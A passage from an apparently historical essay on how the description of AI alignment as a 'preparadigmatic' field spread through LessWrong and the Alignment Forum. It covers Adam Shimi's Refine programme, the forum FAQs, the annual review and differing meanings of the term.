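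Shimi does not mention Kuhn or use the word "paradigm" in this essay. His premise that no existing approach suffices resembles Wentworth's view that the right frames were missing, and his remark about breadth fits a field where each school starts again from the foundations. But it is not clear that Kuhn would have recommended Shimi's remedy. Franklin's school gave electricians a paradigm by developing one partial view in depth. More schools might raise the chance that one succeeds in this way, but they also leave fewer people to develop each view. Shimi was also not trying to bring the schools together.

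The argument is weakest where it moves from the lack of a full solution to the need for new approaches. A young approach may be incomplete simply because too few people have worked on it. If so, the same facts would support sending newcomers to the existing schools.

### How Refine worked

The announcement offered a paid fellowship to people who wanted to find and test "research bets", meaning ideas promising enough to try for a few months. Participants would receive travel, housing and about $3,000 a month after tax, and would not have to work on Conjecture's research or Shimi's ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first group.

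Shimi looked above all for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase he took from the investor Paul Graham. His second criterion was access to unusual ideas, and his last was an understanding of alignment. He thought familiarity with the field could help a beginner but also narrow their sense of what was worth trying. To illustrate where new ideas come from, the announcement quoted a story about a professional juggler who took his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine rather than from other jugglers.

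The programme ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Five people took part: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before they started, the participants were to read posts by five researchers with different views of the problem, including Wentworth, Christiano and Soares. Shimi planned to spend the first week on the history and philosophy of science. According to *Refine's First Blog Post Day*, the participants spent a week on readings, discussions and exercises about topics such as productive mistakes and epistemological vigilance, and then published their first posts. The second week was to cover a map of conceptual alignment research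 and an account of the core problem. Shimi described that problem as "unbounded atomic optimization", meaning an AI system changing the world to an unlimited degree in a way that no one can interrupt.

Participants then spent ten weeks generating ideas. A participant would propose an idea and discuss with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no clear way to improve it, the participant wrote it up and started in a new direction. Otherwise, the participant pursued the questions raised in the discussion. Shimi was the only mentor. He hoped that, as a generalist who saw some value and some problems in nearly every approach, he would pass on fewer commitments than a specialist would.

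Established researchers were to judge the results at the end. Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and Wentworth each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

Shimi distinguished Refine from other programmes mainly by its approach to existing research. SERI MATS, run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, matched newcomers with established researchers, which he called an "accelerated PhD". PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruited from other disciplines, aimed for variety but did not necessarily try to create new alignment researchers or approaches. He thought the AGI Safety Fundamentals course strongly reflected Richard Ngo's view of the problem.

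The field's several training programmes, each built around particular researchers' assumptions, looked something like Kuhn's early schools. But they also gave newcomers recognized agendas to join. Refine made sense only if those agendas were influential enough to shape how beginners thought.

### Kuhn in the team's essays

In an August 2022 essay for Refine's second blog post day, Shimi criticized Karl Popper, Kuhn and even Paul Feyerabend for looking for a few simple rules that would apply to all of science. He praised Kuhn's account of normal science but thought all three had overlooked how much a good research strategy depends on its circumstances.

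Shimi's example was a rule of thumb that the physicist A. Zee calls the dull function hypothesis. Physicists who have to guess the function behind some data assume it is simple and well behaved, such as a constant or an exponential. The guess usually works in physics but fails for social processes and for the tasks that advanced machine-learning systems perform, where the functions are far more complicated. He concluded that physicists owed their success partly to easy conditions, and that physics was a poor model for other sciences. He wanted to describe which research strategies work under which conditions, so that alignment researchers could choose among them.

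If Shimi was right about physics, the comparison between alignment and early optics is also weaker. Kuhn took most of his main examples from astronomy, optics, electricity and chemistry. A field that works under very different conditions need not pass through the same stages, so its lack of agreement may not mean that it is at an early stage.

The LessWrong essay *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, apparently also by Shimi, goes further. It attributes an "extreme paradigmatism" to Kuhn, in which a science can have only one paradigm at a time, and claims that parallel lines of research are far more common and more important in science than he thought. That describes Kuhn's 1962 book better than his Postscript, which leaves room for many paradigms within one science. Still, if mature sciences usually pursue several lines of research at once, the variety of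 approaches to alignment is not a sign that the field is immature.

A reader of Shimi's August essay later defended Kuhn, pointing out that Kuhn had described a pre-paradigmatic period in which several paradigms compete. The reader placed alignment in that period. So Shimi's criticism of Kuhn was compatible with his readers' use of Kuhn's term.

### Interviews about how researchers work

In September 2022, Shimi's *Methodological Therapy* (2022) set out the team's plan to help established researchers directly. The team had interviewed Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Byrnes and Abram Demski, as well as researchers at Conjecture and participants in Refine. It asked them what was holding up their research and how they spent their time. They often described four activities as difficult and laborious. Starting with the most frequently mentioned, these were running experiments, formalizing intuitions,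 unifying separate insights into a coherent frame, and proving theorems.

The team responded that none of the four is strictly necessary for producing knowledge, and gave an exception for each. Einstein arrived at relativity by working from known laws of physics, without new experiments. Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them. The International Temperature Scale uses polynomials to join 14 scales and ranges, without a unifying account. Complexity theorists have gathered evidence that P does not equal NP without proving it.

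Shimi inferred that researchers might be following "cached methodologies", habits of research that they no longer recognize as choices. For example, someone who believes experiments exist only to refute hypotheses may never run one just to explore. Later sciences had similarly copied the methods of physics where those methods did not work. He proposed a kind of therapy, in which the team would help researchers notice such habits, show them alternatives from the history of science, and take care not to discard a habit that served a purpose. The team planned to try this first on Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine.

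One commenter objected that each historical example used at least one of the other activities on the list. Physicists also divide the work, so a theorist who runs no experiments may depend on someone else's. Shimi answered that he had meant only that people can come to think every project requires a given activity. The commenter accepted this and recalled adopting a supervisor's methods during a physics PhD, partly because of the pressure to publish. Another commenter suggested interviewing researchers outside alignment, who might notice something that the whole field was missing.

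*Methodological Therapy* mentions Kuhn only in a footnote, where Shimi accepts that his account shares some points with Kuhn's scientific revolutions but credits Bachelard with having had the idea much earlier. In Bachelard's view, science progresses when researchers expose and reshape assumptions they had stopped noticing. This applies to mature sciences as well as new ones, and Bachelard's main examples in the essay come from physics.

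The interviews could have been better evidence about the state of the field than one researcher's impressions, but the team asked about obstacles to research, not about agreement among researchers. Of the obstacles reported, only the difficulty of unifying insights into a coherent frame resembles the lack of a paradigm, and researchers mentioned difficulty with two other activities more often. Researchers with rival views of alignment reported some of the same obstacles, which suggests they had something in common, although mathematicians and physicists might list similar ones.

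### "0/5"

The pilot's original aim was to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In November, Shimi reported in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants had become one. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

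Shimi was pleased with much else about the programme. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong's *Refine*, a list of posts connected with the programme, includes one by Bricman on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios and one by Chin Ze Shen on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. All five participants said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several established researchers thought the participants now understood the alignment problem deeply. Others gave negative feedback, but Shimi gave more weight to the praise because he considered the field generally negative.

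Shimi traced the failure to three causes. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and the LessWrong community, so he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He had not selected strictly enough for the traits an independent researcher needs, such as the ability to generate ideas and to tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of the work. And the programme had consisted mostly of discussing his own ideas and giving feedback. He now thought participants should have started with explicit exercises, attempts to find holes in models of alignment, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art".

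The last recommendation changes the emphasis of the July essay, where Shimi warned against believing that beginners must know all the literature. A tour covers much less than that, but he had come to think that people need to know the existing approaches before they can quickly produce worthwhile new ones. This implies that those approaches contain knowledge worth building on.

The result is weak evidence on whether alignment lacked a paradigm, because there were only five participants, they came from similar communities, and some already knew the field. Established approaches may have covered the problem better than Shimi assumed, since newcomers with a generalist mentor still ended up near them, but Shimi's explanations are enough to account for that. A later commenter also thought his standard was too harsh, because even a well-run programme would rarely produce a genuinely new direction,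 and three months was too short.

Shimi then questioned the aim itself, which was to train people to find new directions. He thought this left the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense if the field had decades or if he had no ideas of his own. But he believed that he had a promising angle in the epistemology team's work, and that most people who organized training programmes were better at it than he was. He therefore planned no second cohort.

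### How much originality do newcomers need?

Shimi hoped that other programmes would take over part of Refine's role. He told a commenter that he had shared some of his ideas about epistemology and a basic reading list in the history of science with the organizers of SERI MATS. He did not expect them to recruit people from very different backgrounds, though PIBBSS might.

In April 2023 a forum user published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which calls for more such teaching. The letter argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, and its first reason is that "The field is pre-paradigmatic". It offers no argument for this and does not mention Kuhn. Its other reasons are the difficulties Shimi had described, the connection between alignment and ethics, and the fact that independent researchers usually can't do the experimental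 work that companies do. University students may pick up philosophy of science from their supervisors over several years, but SERI MATS lasted only months, so the letter-writer wanted seminars on it.

The programme's director replied that the curriculum already included workshops on research strategy, and that the organizers planned workshops on "originality" for the summer. This led to a disagreement over Shimi's appeal for "far more conceptual AI alignment research approaches". The letter-writer opposed maximizing originality. Because resources and time were limited, he thought the ideal number of approaches was probably five to seven, or even fewer. He expected AI developers to need to combine several approaches, each covering part of the complexity of human values. He thought a portfolio of more than three or four would cover nearly all of it, so he preferred to develop approaches that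 already had some momentum.

The director answered that SERI MATS did not aim to maximize originality either, but tried to combine broad knowledge, technical depth and careful thought about how to do research. He disagreed with Shimi less strongly than the letter-writer did, however. He saw some chance that the field would need "radically new paradigms" beyond known techniques such as training models on human feedback and building tools to inspect them.

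The two men disagreed about whether the existing approaches together leave a serious gap. The word "pre-paradigmatic" did not help them settle this. The letter-writer called the field pre-paradigmatic and recommended concentrating on its existing approaches, whereas Shimi had used similar reasoning to recommend new ones. Both men also used "paradigm" to mean a technical approach to aligning AI systems, and a field can have several such approaches without its researchers sharing any of them.

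Another commenter thought the letter-writer was wrong to treat SERI MATS as an incubator for independent research, because the programme partly aimed to prepare people for jobs at existing organizations. The letter-writer agreed that people who join a team with a clear agenda have less need of philosophy of science. If so, how preparadigmatic alignment seems to newcomers may depend on where they work.

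### After Refine

Conjecture reviewed all its research in *A Retrospective After 8 Months of Work* (2022), a day before Shimi published his retrospective. The company wrote that most of its efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. It credited the epistemology team with clarifying its strategy, but judged that the team had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it. Refine had been better at bringing people into the field than at producing research. Conjecture still believed that the field needed a large portfolio of bets, but it had limited money and decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda that would include epistemology.

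The company also later supported the kind of programme to which Refine had been an alternative. It sponsored a London cohort of SERI MATS, and in April 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $245,000 for Conjecture's collaboration on the programme (*Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*). By June 2023 Shimi had moved on to other projects. Conjecture's published plans turned towards products, and in December 2024 it described its approach as "Cognitive Software".

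Refine never ran again, and the AI Alignment Forum's page on it, last edited in November 2025, describes it in the past tense. Some people still wanted more programmes like it. *AI safety undervalues founders* names Refine as a model for "agenda incubators" and argues that if the field is short of ideas, funders should back many attempts and expect only a few to succeed.

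## How did the forums carry the word to new readers?

By April 2023, the open letter to SERI MATS took it for granted that alignment was pre-paradigmatic. Few people could have learned the word from a programme like Refine, which had only five participants, but anyone could read the forums. Newcomers might have met it on the Alignment Forum's own introductory page, in the essays that LessWrong users selected in their annual review, or in Wentworth's guide to independent research, which dozens of later posts and comments linked to.

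### The Alignment Forum's two FAQs

When the AI Alignment Forum officially opened on 29 October 2018, its developers, Habryka, Pace and colleagues, published *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*. It expressed an idea similar to "pre-paradigmatic", though neither that word nor "paradigm" appears in it. They wrote that the field needed to coordinate many researchers who had "significantly different approaches", and they hoped an online forum would help it form good standards and methods. Two decades earlier, they might have chosen a journal or a conference for this purpose. They also complained that it was unclear what writers on existing sites could treat as common knowledge.

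The developers had surveyed the people they invited to the beta version, and 34 replied. Respondents rated types of post from 1 to 5 by how often they wanted to see them, where 4 meant once every week or two on a forum with one post a day. New theoretical research typical of groups such as MIRI averaged 4.4, and new machine-learning research typical of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2. Informal discussion of methods, background assumptions and people's reasons for choosing an agenda averaged 4.1. Kuhn thought that researchers who share a paradigm seldom debate such things, so this result fits the later description of the field as preparadigmatic. But the sample was small, and people may enjoy reading about methods in any field.

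The forum's staff already used "paradigm", but to mean a school of thought. When Raymond Arnold announced the beta version in July 2018, he described agent foundations as one paradigm among several and wanted people working in different ones to talk to each other.

About three years later, the LessWrong team, which maintains the forum, published a revised version, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). The team mentioned a change to the submission rules "as of August 2021" and wrote that the forum was nearing its third birthday, which dates the text to between August and late October. The team now called better communication between researchers "one of the best things we could do to help the pre-paradigmatic field".

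| Subject | Launch FAQ, October 2018 | Revised FAQ, autumn 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the field needs a forum | To coordinate researchers with "significantly different approaches" | To help "the pre-paradigmatic field" |
| What the recommended introductory sequences cover | "some of the major approaches to alignment" | "several different paradigms of thought" |
| What newcomers can do there | Get involved more easily than before | "get up to speed on the research paradigms" |
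| What the forum should help the field to develop | Standards and methodologies | Standards and methodologies |

The team added the word "pre-paradigmatic" without defining it, mentioning Kuhn or offering a new argument, and kept most of its earlier reasoning. Wentworth spent a whole section of his guide explaining why he thought alignment lacked a paradigm, but the FAQ used the word in passing, as if it were common knowledge. A newcomer could easily have concluded that everyone in the field agreed that it was preparadigmatic.

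On the same page, the team called alignment pre-paradigmatic and offered newcomers an introduction to several of its paradigms. The team was probably using "paradigms" to mean approaches, as Arnold had in 2018, though the two statements are also compatible under Kuhn's Postscript, in which every early school has a paradigm of some kind. The team recommended four sequences: *Embedded Agency* by Garrabrant and Demski, *Iterated Amplification* by Christiano, *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah, and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo. A newcomer who read all four would have seen that the field had several starting points.

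The staff were probably following other people's usage when they added the word to the FAQ. Arnold, one of the forum's four original developers, had commented early in 2021 that he heard many people call alignment preparadigmatic, and the revised FAQ came out months later. It also came out before Wentworth's guide, so the staff cannot have taken the word from there. The FAQ could still have spread the word further.

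Some newcomers had a practical reason to open the FAQ. From August 2021, non-members could submit posts directly to the Alignment Forum. The site shows them a notice, *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, that refers them to the FAQ for details. But they could read the answers about submissions and membership without reaching the sentence about the pre-paradigmatic field.

At least one newcomer used the FAQ to decide what to read. This reader commented that it was the first place they had found clear advice when they became interested in alignment in late 2021. They started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, found it a confusing introduction, and did not immediately realise that there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. They did not mention the FAQ's description of the field.

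The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, which is also its About page, still contained the phrase in September 2026, but this is weak evidence of what the staff believe now. Readers had pointed out that the FAQ's reading list included nothing on interpretability and none of Christiano's later work. Staff agreed that it needed an update, and one offered to use any replacement paragraph anyone sent in, but the list still has the same four sequences. Since the staff didn't revise the part they admitted was out of date, they may have left the phrase in through neglect too.

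### What LessWrong's annual review rewarded

LessWrong users review older posts each year and vote on how important each one was as an intellectual contribution. They reviewed the posts of 2021 in the winter of 2022–23. Staff use the results to award prizes and choose posts for collections, so the review can bring an essay to people who missed it when it came out.

The review had three phases. In the first, voters could give each post a positive or negative vote with a strength of 1, 4 or 9, which used 1, 10 or 45 points. If a voter used more than 500 points, all their votes were weakened in proportion, so they could give the strongest vote to eleven posts, or the middle one to fifty, without a penalty. Users then had a month to review the posts that had at least two positive votes. Posts that received at least one review went to a final vote.

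According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted, and 149 of the 452 nominated posts received a review. Wentworth's *The Plan*, which uses the word "preparadigmatic", came 22nd, and his selection theorems programme, which does not use it in its main text, came 25th. His guide to independent research contains his fullest case that alignment was preparadigmatic, but it came 91st.

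Voters judged whole posts, so these rankings don't show whether they agreed with the claim. Someone could think the guide useful but too practical to count as an important intellectual contribution. Anyone could write a review, but only people who had registered before January 2021 could vote, which excluded the newest readers, including those who discovered the forum through the revised FAQ.

Arnold gave established users still more influence when he awarded the prizes. He ranked posts mainly by a score that gave users with at least 1,000 karma three times the voting weight of others (*Prizes for the 2021 Review*, 2023). He awarded $400 each to *The Plan* and the selection theorems programme, and nothing to the guide. Ten of Wentworth's posts won prizes totalling $2,800, more than any other author received. Regular users clearly valued his writing, which gave new readers a reason to look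 at the rest of it, including the essays that called the field preparadigmatic.

In the review that called selection theorems a promising paradigm, DragonGod compared them to the study of how fast algorithms can run. His example was a result about sorting. An algorithm that sorts *n* items by comparing two at a time must distinguish *n*! possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders. Five items, for instance, have 120 possible orders, but six comparisons can distinguish only 64. Any such algorithm, on any computer and in any programming language, therefore sometimes needs at least seven comparisons to sort five items.

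DragonGod hoped for theorems about AI systems that would be just as general. They would hold however people designed and trained a system, and so would survive what he called "paradigm shifts" in AI. He therefore used "paradigm" in the same review both for a line of safety research and for a way of building AI. Shimi had also drawn a comparison with the theory of algorithms, but as an example of a field with a paradigm that alignment lacked. DragonGod's use of the word does not contradict Shimi, because he was describing what he hoped selection theorems would become. But a newcomer who read both might well have wondered whether alignment had a paradigm.

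### Who linked to Wentworth's guide

Wentworth's guide did much better as a link in other people's advice than in the review. The copy of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the posts and comments that link to the guide. At least 24 posts and 14 comments linked to it between its publication on 19 November 2021 and October 2023, counting only once any post that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum.

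| Type of post | Number | Dates | Highest karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides to starting in AI safety | 6 | March 2022 to May 2023 | 259 |
| Announcements of training programmes | 3 | April 2022 to October 2023 | 144 |
| Surveys of funding and charities | 2 | December 2021 and July 2023 | 176 |
| Other posts | 13 | November 2021 to May 2023 | 251 |

Three of the career guides came out within ten weeks in the spring of 2022: "AI safety starter pack" on the EA Forum on 28 March (score 123), "How to become an AI safety researcher" on 12 April (110), and "How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment" on 4 June (259). Shimi's announcement of Refine in April 2022 also linked to Wentworth's guide, as did two calls for applicants to SERI MATS in 2023. Anyone looking for a way into the field at that time had a good chance of seeing the link more than once.

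A link gave readers a chance to see the word, but it does not show that they clicked, read the section headed "Preparadigmicity", or believed it. Many people who linked to the guide may also have cared more about its other contents. The two surveys of funding and charities, for example, probably linked to it more for its advice on grants than for its comparison with early optics. The post in the last row that scored 251 was a collection of mental health resources.

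One of the 24 posts did repeat the word. On 14 February 2022, someone posted a summary of the guide on the EA Forum and wrote that researchers should explain their ideas to create shared understanding in the "preparadigmatic" field of agency. The summary puts the word in quotation marks without explaining it, and applies it only to agency, although Wentworth had described both alignment and agency that way. The post scored 10 and received no comments, so it probably introduced few people to the word. The much more popular career guides could have introduced it to far more people, but only if their readers went on to open Wentworth's guide.

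Some people also recommended the guide privately. One user, who reviewed it for the annual review, had sent it to several people over the previous year and expected to keep doing so. The reviewer thought it especially valuable for conceptual research, where the route in was the "least well-paved", while empirical work was generally more straightforward to learn. This resembles Wentworth's concession to Filan about the more paradigmatic parts of the field, but the reviewer was discussing how people enter the field, not whether it had a paradigm.

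A second reviewer wanted to hear from someone who had started independent research because of the guide, or from a grantmaker or senior researcher who had seen its influence on newcomers. Such testimony would be better evidence than a list of links. After rereading the guide, the same reviewer called it a good introduction to "the John Wentworth worldview". So at least one experienced reader saw it as one researcher's picture of the field, although Wentworth had presented the field's preparadigmatic state as a plain fact that newcomers should know.

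It is also hard to tell whether a particular writer got the word from a particular link. The SERI MATS call that linked to the guide appeared on 8 April 2023, the same month as the open letter that called alignment pre-paradigmatic. But the letter's writer could have picked up the word from Wentworth, the Alignment Forum's FAQ, Kuhn or a conversation.

### Newsletters and audio versions

Summaries did not always keep a writer's vocabulary. For example, the commenter who summarised Shimi's framing essay for the *Alignment Newsletter* used MIRI's term "deconfused", so subscribers could have learned of the idea without seeing the word "preparadigmatic".

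The Nonlinear Library used text-to-speech software to turn popular posts from the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and other blogs into podcast episodes that kept the exact wording. The episodes reached people when they could not read a forum. For example, one listener got through six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep.

The Nonlinear Library used software to select forum posts and record them unchanged as audio. Its episodes include the Alignment Forum's 2018 launch FAQ, which does not contain the word "preparadigmatic". If the software selected a post that did, the episode would have brought the word to more people. It would not be evidence that anyone else had adopted the description, because nobody had to agree with a post, or even read it, for the software to record it. The library published thousands of episodes and then closed because the forums had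 official audio channels by then.

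## How common was the claim by 2023, and did its users mean the same thing?

By 2023 some forum users treated the description as settled. On 30 April, shminux (2023) wrote in the LessWrong post *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* that people in "the local AI alignment circles" generally accepted that the whole field was "pre-paradigmatic, in the Kuhnian sense". The post gives no evidence, but others had the same impression. In August 2022 someone still forming views about AI safety wrote on the EA Forum that they often saw the phrase "AI Alignment is pre-paradigmatic". In September 2023 Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, also said that people described the field this way.

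Arnold's comment of early 2021 brings the total to four such reports in under three years. But all four writers used the same few forums, and shminux's "local" is an important qualification. A machine-learning researcher at a university might have worked on alignment for years without coming across the word "preparadigmatic".

### Uses in 2022 and 2023

Some writers used the description to introduce a proposal of their own. Cameron Berg's *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research* (2022), a LessWrong sequence dated 31 January, set out a framework for the whole field. Berg credited Wentworth with the description and took a definition of it from the American Psychological Association (APA). He divided work on a problem into three stages: working out which phenomenon to understand, working out which questions to ask about it, and answering them. For the last stage, researchers may need new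 tools, as biologists needed the microscope.

Berg used "preparadigmatic" to mean that research on AGI safety had not reached the stage of finding answers. He therefore proposed five questions that he thought the field had to answer and arranged them in a flowchart, but did not try to answer them himself. He hoped that researchers with very different assumptions could pursue their own agendas within this common framework. This order differs from Kuhn's account of electricity, in which researchers stopped debating their foundations only after Franklin's success with the Leyden jar.

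Introductions for newcomers presented the description as fact. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, on the EA Forum, gives the APA's definition of a science at a "primitive stage of development", without a consensus on its subject matter or how to approach it. Berg had changed "primitive" to "very early". *AI Risk Intro 2*, also on the EA Forum, opens with the heading "A Pre-Paradigmatic Field" and a nearly identical definition, in which the stage is "early". Both texts taught beginners the word through a definition that psychologists had written for their own use, with no account of Newton's optics or Franklin's electricity. The newcomer's guide also promises to cover some of the field's "paradigms", much as the Alignment Forum's FAQ does. An online textbook on AGI includes *A Note On Pre-Paradigmatic Science*, although Kuhn associated textbooks with fields that already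 have a paradigm.

Others applied the word to one kind of research within the field. *Pragmatic AI Safety* contrasts "pre-paradigmatic research", which cannot easily absorb many more researchers, with an approach based on the methods and precedents of machine learning. It offers this approach as a new paradigm that would complement the existing ones. In this usage, a single field can contain both a paradigm and pre-paradigmatic research.

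A LessWrong commenter likewise wrote that "MIRI-style preparadigmatic research" could mean either finding and writing about a flaw in somebody else's paradigm or finding and writing about a useful new one. The commenter thought that nearly all such work on the forum was the first kind, because social media rewards it, and compared the forum's users to "a bunch of crabs in a bucket". The commenter had seen much less fault-finding in academic-style papers on alignment, and advised newcomers not to seek MIRI's attention or high scores on the forum. The commenter gave no figures, but if the observation is right, the forum's incentives produced some of the disagreement that Wentworth and others attributed to the difficulty of the subject.

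In another thread, a commenter worried that several funders in effective altruism, by saying they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research, had given the people they paid a strong incentive never to settle on a paradigm. The commenter also described an extreme form of the attitude, in which a person rejects every existing paradigm as fundamentally flawed and so never has to examine the policies that might follow from one.

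Someone replied by classifying current work on circuits inside neural networks and on biased datasets as paradigmatic, and agent foundations and Christiano's iterated amplification as pre-paradigmatic. But Olah and colleagues, who had done much of the work on circuits, had called interpretability pre-paradigmatic in 2020. So people who used the word disagreed about which research it described.

The commenter who had raised the funding problem accepted that the work on circuits and datasets was paradigmatic, because machine-learning researchers as a group supported it. But the commenter argued that agent foundations and iterated amplification also had a paradigm, among effective altruists and the community around LessWrong. This resembles Kuhn's Postscript, in which a paradigm belongs to a group of people. The commenter associated the "'pre-paradigmatic' narratives" with MIRI and Wentworth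 in particular, and took them to mean that established research institutions were not even using the right tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a different complaint, that these institutions' constraints and cultures kept them from working on the most important versions of the questions.

| Date | Source | What it describes as preparadigmatic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
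| January 2022 | Berg's sequence | Research on AGI safety | Researchers should first agree on the questions |
| February 2022 | EA Forum summary of Wentworth's guide | The theory of agency | Researchers should explain their ideas to build shared understanding |
| c. 2022 | LessWrong comment on two ways to do research | MIRI's style of research | Newcomers should look for new paradigms and not for approval on the forum |
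| c. 2022 | Comment on funders | A style of research, and an attitude | Funding it discourages people from settling on a paradigm |
| c. 2022 | *Pragmatic AI Safety* | A style of research | The field also needs an approach that more people can join |
| August 2022 | EA Forum post on disagreements | Alignment | Researchers should examine the assumptions behind each agenda |
| c. 2022 | *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* | AI safety | Newcomers should learn about several approaches |
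| c. 2022 | *AI Risk Intro 2* | AI safety | Newcomers should sample several problems and solutions |
| April 2023 | Open letter to SERI MATS | Alignment | Independent researchers need philosophy of science |
| April 2023 | shminux's post | Alignment | Nobody should be very confident about whether AI will cause extinction |
| September 2023 | Ruby's dialogue | Alignment, in other people's words | Agreement on what counts as progress matters more than the field's phase |

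### Counting the word

No known count shows how often forum users wrote "preparadigmatic" in each year. A list of examples is a poor substitute because it leaves out posts that discuss alignment without using the word. It also mixes people who made the claim with people who reported or criticised it.

The forums were growing, so a rise in the number of uses would not by itself show that the word had become more common. Kirchner and colleagues collected the existing alignment research and analysed it by computer in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), and found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. In a summary for forum readers, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they reported rapid growth in publications on the Alignment Forum. For example, if a forum published 500 posts in one year and 1,000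 in the next, and the word appeared in 20 and then 40 of them, the number of posts using it would double while their share stayed at 4%.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that a small number of people wrote a large share of the articles. A few prolific writers who liked the word could raise the count considerably, so a useful count would include how many different people used it. Kirchner and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could search it for both spellings and divide the result by the number of articles in each year. That search would not cover 2023, when shminux called the claim generally accepted. Such data can also mislead. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by an apparent recent decline in alignment papers on the preprint site arXiv, then discovered that it was spurious.

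The way writers introduced the word gives some idea of how familiar it was. Both EA Forum introductions define it, presumably because their writers didn't expect beginners to know it. In 2023 shminux put "pre-paradigmatic" in a post's title without explanation, though the post still linked to a short summary of Kuhn's phases. The Nonlinear Library recorded that post, so podcast listeners heard the word in an episode title.

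### Doubts about whether people agreed on the meaning

In a dialogue about paradigms, intellectual progress and social consensus, published on 5 September 2023, the LessWrong team member Ruby wrote that people called alignment pre-paradigmatic without seeming to share precise models of what that meant, or at least that he did not know what they meant. He added that most of them did not seem to have read Kuhn. Ruby's work on LessWrong gave him a good view of how its users wrote, though he had not surveyed anyone. His team had added the word to the Alignment Forum's FAQ two years earlier without defining it.

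Ruby had once thought that alignment should become paradigmatic as soon as possible, because research in that phase looks more productive and more people can take part in it. He now believed that finding the right paradigm is at least as much of the work as the research done within it. He wanted the field to be able to create a paradigm, recognise when it was failing and create another.

Ruby mainly argued that whether a field has a paradigm matters less than people think. With or without one, researchers depend on their community to agree about what counts as progress. If they cannot agree, their work does not accumulate, however many ideas they share. He wanted people to worry less about the phase their field was in and more about how well they reached agreement with one another and with reality. He suggested that LessWrong could help by improving its karma system and annual review and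 by starting a journal. He also mentioned a colleague's idea of giving people tokens they could spend on a 10-to-15-hour review of a post.

The other speaker doubted that anyone could steer a field towards a good paradigm from above, because so much depends on which agendas individuals choose and how ideas spread socially. The speaker also feared that a public rating of research would make things worse, because people would aim for the rating or follow the crowd instead of making up their own minds. Ruby replied that a community has no direct access to reality in any field, because people always have to judge the evidence together. But he agreed that popularity distorts judgement when researchers cannot build things and see whether they work.

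One reader asked how much alignment researchers agreed about progress, and suspected that even those who thought the problem was hard, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano, disagreed a good deal. The reader suggested testing this by listing older results that researchers now regard as progress, then using old karma scores and citations to estimate what people thought of them at the time. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

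Ruby called the way a community decides whose research is good "eigen-evaluation", after the mathematics behind PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. A person's opinion has more weight if people whose opinions have weight think well of that person. Suppose Ann endorses only Ben's work, Ben endorses Ann's and Cal's equally, and Cal endorses only Ann's. They start with equal weight, and in each round everyone passes their weight on to the people they endorse. The weights depend only on these endorsements, not on whether anyone's research works, and they settle at 40% for Ann, 40% for Ben and 20% for Cal. Ben ends up level with Ann, though only she endorses him, because she gives him all her weight.

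In a LessWrong post of July 2024, Ruby contrasted eigen-evaluation with judging research by whether it helps people reach a goal. Nobody has aligned a superintelligent AI, so calling alignment research "good" is currently a prediction that it will help. He thought eigen-evaluation was a reasonable way to combine such predictions but left more room for error, especially when people deferred to well-known researchers.

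A commenter on the 2024 post objected that people can reach agreement through arguments without relying on anyone's reputation. If everybody in a group multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, some will get it wrong, but whoever got 1,541 can show the others why it is right. The commenter thought alignment researchers should work this way, and saw the dominance of reputation as a failure. Ruby accepted the arithmetic example but doubted that the method would extend to alignment research. The disagreement matters for the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic, because a field whose members all defer to the same few people could be mistaken for one with a paradigm.

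### Four meanings

Writers on the forums used "preparadigmatic" for at least four conditions, often without separating them.

| Meaning | Where it appears | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: researchers lack the right concepts and questions | Wentworth's guide; Berg's stages | Concepts that keep working when researchers apply them to new kinds of AI system |
| Disagreement: researchers start from different assumptions | The EA Forum post of August 2022 | Rival schools that agree on what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded |
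| Lack of standards: researchers do not agree on what good work is | Ruby's dialogue | Judges from rival schools who rate the same work similarly |
| Youth: the field is at an early stage | The introductions for newcomers | A long record of research |

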